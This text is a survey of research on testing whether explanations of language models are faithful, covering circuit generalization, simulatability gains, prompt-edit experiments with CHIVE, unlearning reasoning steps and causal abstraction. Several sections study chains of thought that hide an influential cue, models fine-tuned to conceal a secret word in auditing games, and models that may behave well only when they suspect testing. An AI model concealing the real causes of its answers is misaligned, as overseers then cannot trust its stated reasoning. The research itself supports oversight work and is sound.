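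The circuit may still be right about the first object despite this drop, because the model may use different parts for the eighth. In that case, the circuit is a correct explanation with a narrow scope. Rai and colleagues take such failures as evidence that a model can handle one task with several mechanisms. Failure on new inputs shows that an explanation doesn't cover those inputs, but we need other evidence to tell whether it was already wrong on the old ones.

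A natural remedy is to build the explanation from a wider range of inputs, but a good score can then hide a mixture. The researchers combined arithmetic prompts with box prompts and looked for a single circuit in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

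Ninety-eight percent of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. So the mixed circuit seems to be two mechanisms joined together, although it would look like one mechanism that handles both tasks from its scores alone.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes transfer to a related task as one of its six checks. In one pairing, a circuit for questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge must also work on questions about hazardous biology. A failure would count against the claim that the circuit handles hazardous knowledge in general, but not against the claim that it handles cybersecurity.

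Testers can also overlook the kind of input that matters. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no experiment with bars and grids could have revealed what those neurons do.

### Predicting behavior from the inside

Ideally, researchers could study a model on familiar inputs and predict how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) names this as a goal but says that detecting failures to generalize remains a significant challenge for current methods. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made such predictions for small models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

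They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

$$\text{Counting rule: } o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{Nesting rule: } o(n) = c(n) \text{, and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

The string `())(` is valid under the counting rule but not under the nesting rule, because after three symbols more parentheses have closed than opened. The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree. All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, but on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

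A small third group of models classified a string as valid whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. These models cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, an explanation could account for everything these models do on familiar inputs and still omit the mechanism that controls their behavior on new ones.

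The researchers then looked inside the models for signs of each rule, using only familiar strings. In some attention heads, the amount of attention separated the positions that break the nesting condition, where $o(j) < c(j)$, from those that satisfy it. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings, both among two-layer models and among three-layer models. One-layer models had no such heads, and none learned the nesting rule.

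The team tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding symbols. Some models had heads that always attended more to the violations, and these models followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected. But most of the heads were sign-matching heads, which attend to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation. Models with sign-matching heads on the new strings followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so these heads had made the models follow the rule less well, even though having them was a sign that a model would follow it.

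These effects were hard to predict from familiar strings. The ablation reduced accuracy on those strings by an average of only 0.6 percent, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. An ablation that changes nothing on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part does nothing.

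They repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can bark will eat" into a question, a model must move the main auxiliary verb, "will", to the front, not the first auxiliary, "can". In the training sentences, the main auxiliary always came first, so moving the main auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary gave the same correct question. Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which models would move it on new ones, but ablating those heads had essentially no effect on which auxiliary the models moved.

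Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers through correlation alone. Such a link can be useful for prediction without revealing a cause. However, Li and colleagues established their own link by comparing hundreds of models whose behavior on new inputs they could check. Someone who oversees a single deployed model can't make such a comparison, and the link may not hold for a model trained differently.

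### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can check a language model on every possible input, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks for which this is nearly possible. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture that shows its outputs for all the inputs in the grid.

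One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images. Users chose the pictures they liked, and an algorithm randomly altered the networks that had drawn them to produce new pictures. After many generations, one of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into standard layers without changing its computation. They then took a second network with the same architecture and random weights, and trained it to copy the skull on a 256-by-256 pixel grid, using gradient descent, the usual training method. The pictures drawn by the two networks look identical.

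Each neuron's activations across the grid also form a picture, so the researchers could compare the networks neuron by neuron. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later neurons build on it, with different neurons for the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network constructs the two halves separately from a patchwork of patterns, and the result becomes symmetric only in the final layer.

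They then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, but the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate pieces do work that one shared piece could do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

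To check whether the trained network contained the same organization in a form that single weights don't reveal, the team redrew its activations along their main directions of variation and changed groups of weights in random directions. The difference between the networks remained. Weight symmetries don't explain it either, since reordering or rescaling neurons could change how quickly the picture responds to a weight but could not make a weight that distorts the picture produce a wink instead. The team found the same contrast with pictures of a butterfly and an apple.

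The pixels are a sample of a continuous square, so the two skull networks might differ at points between pixels. But on every input in the grid, an explanation based on the bred network would correctly predict what the trained network draws and be wrong about how it draws it. The explanation would also mispredict the effect of changing a weight. Kumar and colleagues argue that a fractured network will be harder to train on anything new, because training works by changing weights. Their experiments support this only indirectly, since sweeping a weight through a range of values is not the same as training.

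The trained network can't settle whether language models are fractured in this way, because it was trained on one skull, whereas a language model is trained on many examples of most regularities. Kumar and colleagues say that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, or might just produce more fragments with better scores. There is also no bred language model to compare with a trained one.

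Their evidence about language models comes mostly from behavior. GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but its correct answers don't show whether it had one general procedure for adding or several separate ones that all worked.

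### Whether a hidden difference matters

Lange and a reader posting as jacob_drori disagreed about whether there is any point in asking which of two computations a model uses if both always give the same output. Their exchange is in the comments on *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the study with the hand-built XOR network.

The reader cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This position seems to rest on two premises. The purpose of an explanation is to predict what the model will do on untried inputs, and two explanations that agree on every input make the same predictions. If both premises are true, choosing the wrong one of two such explanations does no harm.

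Lange replied with an example in which two models learn to multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. For 23 × 14, repeated addition goes through 23, 46, 69 and so on up to 322. The school method computes 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230, then adds them. As with the two sorting programs, the answers always match but the steps differ.

The reader did not deny that the two methods differ, and offered to leave the definition of faithfulness to others. The disagreement is over whether an explanation has any purpose beyond predicting outputs.

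The multiplication example assumes perfect multipliers. Repeated addition needs a million steps to multiply 23 by a million, but a network has a fixed number of layers. Two real networks that used these methods would probably start to fail on different numbers, so a tester who tried those numbers could tell the networks apart. This helps the reader's case, because it suggests that many differences in mechanism affect some output.

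But the tester would have to find the right numbers. Saying that the two explanations make the same predictions assumes that they agree on every input, which nobody can establish for a language model. Testers see only a sample of inputs, so they need a reason to expect agreement on the rest. Evidence that the explanation follows the same steps as the model would give them one, so it has some use even for someone who cares only about outputs.

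The premise about the purpose of explanations is easier to reject. Developers also fine-tune and edit models, and the skull networks show that two networks can draw the same picture yet respond very differently to a change in their weights. Some questions are also about the process itself, such as Lange and co-authors' question of whether a model that solves a math problem performs the intermediate calculations or recalls a memorized answer.

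Li and colleagues take a position close to the reader's. They call their goal instrumentalist, after the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe reality. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, consider prediction necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Someone could predict a property of a new model by fitting a curve to earlier training runs without knowing what produces that property. This can matter in practice. The sign-matching heads, for example, help predict which models will follow the nesting rule, but a developer who strengthened them to promote that rule might well weaken it.

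Anyone who insists on the same mechanism must also say how much detail has to match. A person can do the school method starting with the units or the tens, and these could count as one method or two.

### The model and the phenomenon

Scientists sometimes explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease. They then need to know whether the model works the way the disease does. Oh and Jin argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of the model, even together, do not show that it does.

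One of their examples concerns how patients lie or stand for an X-ray. Suppose that in every hospital researchers can reach, sick patients have a different posture from healthy ones. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture will then make the same predictions on all the available images. Adding another hospital helps only if some sick patients there have a healthy patient's posture, or the reverse. Such a patient would show which feature a model uses, but the data contain none. Researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Either would require knowledge about the disease or the patients that the model's accuracy and the explanation don't provide.

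Oh and Jin then remove the misleading feature and suppose that two models agree with the phenomenon on every input. Only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon, but each comes with a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has one of these models cannot tell which one it is from its accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanation. If she assumes that the explanation also describes the phenomenon, she may be right, but only by luck.

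Researchers could try to avoid this by allowing only models with the structure they believe the phenomenon has. A faithful explanation would then describe that structure, but only because the researchers had put it there. The restriction also does not specify how the model carries out each step, so the same problem arises at a finer level of detail.

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon if outside evidence supports them, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon. Their argument doesn't make the explanation less faithful to the model, even if it attributes the model's output to posture or film markers. A hospital needs that explanation to learn why the model flagged a patient, but researchers also have to study the disease to learn how it works.

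## Testing a model's stated reasons by changing the question or the weights

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of an answer only by checking what would follow if the explanation were true. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. Making the patient younger in the question should then sometimes change the answer, and someone who has read the explanation should be better at predicting when it will change. If the model also wrote that heart disease is more common in old age, and used that fact to reach its answer, erasing the fact from the weights should affect the answer.

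### How much an explanation helps a predictor

In a simulatability test, a predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to an altered version. Many guesses will be right without any explanation, because the predictor can assume that the model will repeat its answer or choose a sensible one. Simulatability gain subtracts this baseline:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

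If the predictor is right on 160 of 200 altered questions without explanations (80 percent) and on 172 with them (86 percent), the gain is 6 percentage points. That may be the net result of the explanations leading the predictor to change 20 wrong guesses to right and 8 right guesses to wrong.

Only 40 guesses were wrong to begin with, so the most the explanations could have added was 20 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by this maximum:

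$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{0.86 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.30$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means that the explanations misled the predictor on balance.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on two-way choices from seven datasets. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon quit, or which pedestrians a car should hit. For most datasets, the altered question was another real record that differed in at most two features, so the changes were plausible. Every model's explanations helped, with gains, averaged over five predictor models, of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the maximum.

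Explanations can't remove every prediction error, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different tries. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8 percent. The gain with the model's explanations was 35.6 percent, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

These averages also hide large differences. The normalized gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes cases and 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. For about 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

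### Information about the model or about the task

An explanation may help a predictor by clarifying the question, even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to another family. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

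The models' own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over substitutes written by an outside model. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. Across the five families, the substitutes produced between 88 and 95 percent of the gain from the models' own explanations. A model that had seen only the question and the answer could therefore provide most of what helped the predictors.

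Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same mixture in chains of thought. Their models answered questions about a passage, and a judge model then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Reading Llama-3-8B's chain of thought raised the judge's exact matches by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models' answers. In one successful case, the judge had guessed a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This information was about the passage, so it would have helped the judge predict the answer of any careful reader.

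In this experiment, chains of thought raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, whereas justifications written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4. But Hong and Roth's earlier study of yes-or-no questions found no advantage for chains of thought. In that study, the gain from explanations averaged about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. For example, adding background facts made the stronger judge so accurate without an explanation that an explanation could help little. Gains are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different judges or alterations.

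Developers can also train for the measure. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that let a second model predict the first model's answers. In one version, they added a cue to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and rewarded reasoning that reported the cue's influence if, and only if, removing the cue would change the answer. This raised the second model's score at detecting the influence by about 35 points. In the other version, they altered the questions in many ways, such as by substituting a different substance, and accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training on cues that favored an answer also didn't carry over to cues against one. A model can evidently learn to report one kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining itself in general.

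### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

Researchers know what to look for when they plant a cue, but mistakes in ordinary use have many possible causes that nobody knows in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, an automated method for investigating such cases. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a language model flags surprising behavior. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. A judge model checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation of the behavior.

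One flagged prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. `Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the function multiplies it by `max`, which is 10 here, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. So `max` is not the upper limit, despite its name. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, which did not change what the code does, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

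Other edits narrowed down the cause. The last column gives the label under CHIVE's rules for the claim that an edit changes the error rate by at least 30 points.

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename both parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | True |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% | True |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% | True |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% | True |
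| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Not used |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Not used |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | False |

A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers discard claims in between so that chance variation in 30 responses is unlikely to put a claim on the wrong side of 30 points. They keep up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying.

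Karvonen and colleagues take their labels only from the measured effects of the edits, not from the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The explanations are also limited in scope. The claim that Gemma relied too much on the parameter names is about which prompts produce the error. The experiments support it well, but they don't show what happens inside the network between reading `max` and giving the wrong range.

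### Three tools that read activations

The team used these claims to find out whether interpretability tools help anyone explain a model's behavior. The predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the conversation alone and once with up to five uses of a tool:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
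- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a chosen word, each with a short label.

The table gives the results for Gemma with three predictors. Each number is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
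|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a model that reasons before answering, and for the full set of claims, including those the researchers had removed for vague or confounded causes. Allowing more tool calls did not help either.

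The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often concluded that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that did not, so the two effects roughly canceled.

In one case the predictor got wrong, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behavior, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to fame and treated the default as irrelevant.

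The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior. But of 479 claims about edits that did change the behavior, the descriptions stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6 percent). Looser hints of a link appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

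These results differ from those of earlier auditing games, in which the same kinds of tools helped, but both can be right. In those games, researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and investigators try to discover it. The word is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can find it by looking for a concept that doesn't belong. With `randomNum`, the cause was visible in the prompt. Finding `max` and `min` among the active concepts doesn't help, because any model that reads the code will represent them. The investigator has to work out which of the many things in the prompt produced the error, and a list of active concepts doesn't contain that information.

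Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors to read activations but not to change anything. A predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing activations would come close to doing the same. The negative result therefore does not apply to methods such as overwriting activations, or to tools that trace connections through the weights. The researchers suggest that activations alone may not contain the causal link, or that they contain it but current tools fail to extract it.

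Anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need such predictions. Interpretability tools matter most where no clean edit exists, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. CHIVE can't check a tool's answers in those cases, but there is little reason to trust them if the tool can't identify the cause even when its answers can be checked.

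### Training models to explain themselves

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a different source and on questions with planted cues, which they had not trained on. After training, both were about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation.

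This accuracy need not come from self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanation, but they compared explanations from untrained models on records from tables, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Karvonen and colleagues point to an earlier study that found such an advantage with the same two models and planted cues, and they are unsure why their result differs.

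Training the models to give open-ended explanations worked less well. The researchers asked them why they had given an answer that agreed with a planted cue, and checked whether they cited the cue as the reason only when it had changed the answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent. The smaller one learned to cite the cue almost indiscriminately. When the cue was a user's opinion, it did so in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82 percent where it hadn't.

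When the behavior came from ordinary conversations, the untrained models' explanations did not help predictors. After training, explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the models confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues' positive result seems to depend partly on the setting. A judgment about a patient with eight listed features has few possible reasons, and a model can mention most of them, whereas a strange mistake in a long conversation could have hundreds.

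### Unlearning one written step

Another way to test an explanation is to change the model instead of the question. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the content of one written reasoning step from the weights and check whether the answer changes. Parameter decomposition also removes parts of the weights, but it has to divide up the network first. With unlearning, the written step determines what to remove, and training finds which weights to change.

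The model first writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and the researchers split it into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. Only nouns, verbs, adjectives, names and numbers count in this training, because otherwise the model tended to lose its ability to write out reasoning. A second term in the objective, based on KL divergence, keeps the copy's outputs on steps from other chains close to the original model's. The training changes only the one matrix in each MLP layer that earlier research had linked to stored facts.

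The altered model then answers the question without writing any reasoning, so it can't read the erased content from its own text. If $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ the answer after unlearning step $i$, the chain passes when

$$y^{(i)} \neq y \quad \text{for at least one step } i$$

Each step also gets a score, which is the drop in the probability of the original answer when that step is unlearned. A drop from 0.80 to 0.30 gives a score of 0.50.

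Using this method requires evidence that unlearning erased the intended content and little else. Across four models and four datasets, unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by an average of 19 to 72 percent. The altered models kept their original answers on 95 to 99 percent of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points.

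Between 22 and 71 percent of chains passed, depending on the model and dataset. For comparison, Tutek and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put a mistake into one step of the written chain, counting the chain as faithful if the answer changed. Unlearning changed the answer more often than the inserted mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. When unlearning changed the answer, the altered model's new chain of thought also supported a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of the cases they examined, so the change generally affected the written reasoning as well as the letter chosen.

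Participants rated how well individual steps supported the answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the steps' scores. The steps that seem most convincing to a reader are often not the ones whose removal changes the answer.

### Reasons left out and damage done

If the answer stays the same, the chain may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed to erase the content, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer. For example, a model could answer that penguins can't fly either by recalling that fact or by inferring it from their being built for swimming. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on how often the chains are faithful.

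That is true only if the passes are genuine, and some could be accidents. Unlearning one step changed about 2 percent of the answers to other questions in a typical case, and 5 percent in the worst. A chain has roughly five steps and passes if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in five steps is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10 percent, and in the worst case about 23 percent. Every observed pass rate is higher than the same estimate for its own model and dataset, so accidents can't explain the results as a whole, though they could account for a good part of the lowest rates. Accidents may also be more common than the estimate assumes, because erasing a step is more likely to damage related knowledge, which the question depends on, than unrelated knowledge.

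The same problem affects one of the study's arguments. The more thoroughly the researchers unlearned the steps, the more often the answers changed (a correlation of 0.935), which they took as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, as they acknowledge, and more damage would change more answers whether or not the model had used the steps. Sun describes a graded score, the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer, which at least keeps one accidental change from giving a chain the full score.

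Another weakness of unlearning is that it can only test reasons the model wrote down. Karvonen and colleagues describe a request to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The reasoning didn't mention list position, so there was no sentence about it to unlearn. If erasing the show's popularity happened to change the choice, the reasoning would pass the test even though it omitted the most important cause. Changing the question exposed that cause, but only because the researchers thought to move the show.

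Mathematics and code are also unsuitable for this test, because their steps consist mostly of numbers and operators that the model uses everywhere. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* warns that suppressing them may not remove the step and may disrupt unrelated calculations.

### When context and weights give different verdicts

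Contextual tests alter the question or the written reasoning, while parametric tests alter the weights. Tutek and colleagues argue that contextual tests can mislead in both directions. When a fact is deleted from the written reasoning, it may still be stored in the model's weights, so the model reaches the same answer. Inserting a mistake may lead the model to follow the text instead of using what it would otherwise have used.

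In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted hints in questions and collected the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. In three small models, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought in these cases did not mention the hint, so the usual hint test counts them as unfaithful. They then ran two more tests on these failed chains, unlearning and a filler test. The filler test replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed.

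For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains passed the unlearning test for every dataset and type of hint, counting only cases where the test could be applied. Up to 60 percent passed the filler test. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse pattern, passing the filler test more often and the unlearning test less often. Which model seems more faithful therefore depends on whether the tester changes the text or the weights.

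Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful. It may describe some of what influenced the answer but leave out the hint. To see whether the hint acted through the written reasoning, they split its effect into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and the original chain. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Keeping the original question but using the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30.

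When a hint was framed as a professor's opinion, the real indirect effects were clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The hint shaped the reasoning, which then shifted the answer, so the chains were not just justifications added to a settled answer. But someone reading only the chain would not learn that the professor's opinion mattered, and would fail to predict that removing it changes the answer. The omission is therefore a real fault by the standard of simulatability.

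The researchers also sampled many chains for each question. For the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90 percent for Gemma but below 50 percent for the two Llama models. For two less conversational hints, extra samples made little difference in any of the small models. Incompleteness might explain the result for the professor hint, since a model that sometimes mentions the professor is able to do so, but it is a weaker explanation when the chains almost never mention the hint.

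The comparison relied on a language model to decide whether a chain mentioned the hint, and that model was unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. Some chains labeled as not mentioning the hint did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

### Training for one test and scoring on the other

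If contextual and parametric tests measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. FaithMATE (Sun et al., May 2026) checked this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the best-scoring chain or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one, and scored the trained model on all the tests.

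Four contextual tests served as training targets: cutting the chain of thought short, inserting a mistake into it, replacing it with filler, and paraphrasing it. A fifth, used only for scoring, compared the words in the question that influenced the chain of thought with those that influenced the answer. The parametric test was unlearning.

| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
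| Contextual tests | Unlearning, both datasets | 40 of 48 | 83% |
| Unlearning | Contextual tests, science questions | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Unlearning | Contextual tests, logic questions | 23 of 25 | 92% |

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of test are positively linked but that unlearning is the more reliable target. The counts only weakly support the second conclusion. The last two rows together give 47 of 55, or 85 percent, compared with 83 percent in the other direction, and the researchers excluded one poorly behaved training run from the last row.

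The sizes of the gains are better evidence. On the science questions, training with the filler test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83 percent of the gain from training on unlearning itself. Training with inserted mistakes raised it by only 0.010. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on which contextual test is used, although even the largest gains were small.

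The contextual tests did not always agree with one another either. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Training with inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that training a model to react to changes in its reasoning can make it react to harmless changes too. A chain does well on paraphrasing if the answer stays the same when the wording changes, but it does well on the other three tests if the answer changes when someone damages the chain.

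Positive transfer shows that, for these models and questions, the two kinds of test do not conflict, and that training for one will probably not ruin performance on the other. It does not show that both measure the faithfulness of the chain of thought, because anything that makes answers easier to change could raise both scores. Suppose a model gives its answer to a two-choice question a probability of 0.90, and some disturbance, either to the text or to the weights, divides the odds by 2.7. The probability falls to 0.77 and the answer stays the same. If training had first lowered the model's confidence to 0.60, the same disturbance would reduce it to 0.36. The drop is nearly twice as large and the answer changes, so the model scores better on both kinds of test even though its chain of thought describes its reasoning no more accurately.

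FaithMATE was not designed to separate these possibilities, but some of its findings suggest that the contextual and parametric tests measure different things. Average scores rose on both tests, but the chains that improved most on one were almost entirely different from those that improved most on the other. If the tests measured the same quantity, mostly the same chains should have improved on both. The contextual gains came mostly from chains whose reasoning now agreed with the final answer. Some of the parametric gains came from chains that relied more openly on the relevant fact, while others came from chains whose text had hardly changed.

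## Intervening on the explanation and the model in the same way

When an explanation is an algorithm, researchers can change a value inside it, make the matching change inside the model, and see whether both react alike. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, where each variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value.

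The explanation consists of the algorithm and a map. The map assigns each of the algorithm's internal variables a group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects alone don't reveal where the network represents a variable. The map is therefore a separate claim that can be wrong even when the algorithm is right.

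### Swapping one value

The standard intervention is the interchange intervention:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record the variable's value. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the neurons mapped to that variable.
3. Run both on the base, but overwrite the variable and the neurons with the recorded values, and let the rest of the computation continue.
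4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match. For an algorithm $A$ with a variable $V$, a network $M$ with neurons $H$ mapped to $V$, and a set of inputs $X$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = M_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With large models, researchers use a sample of pairs.

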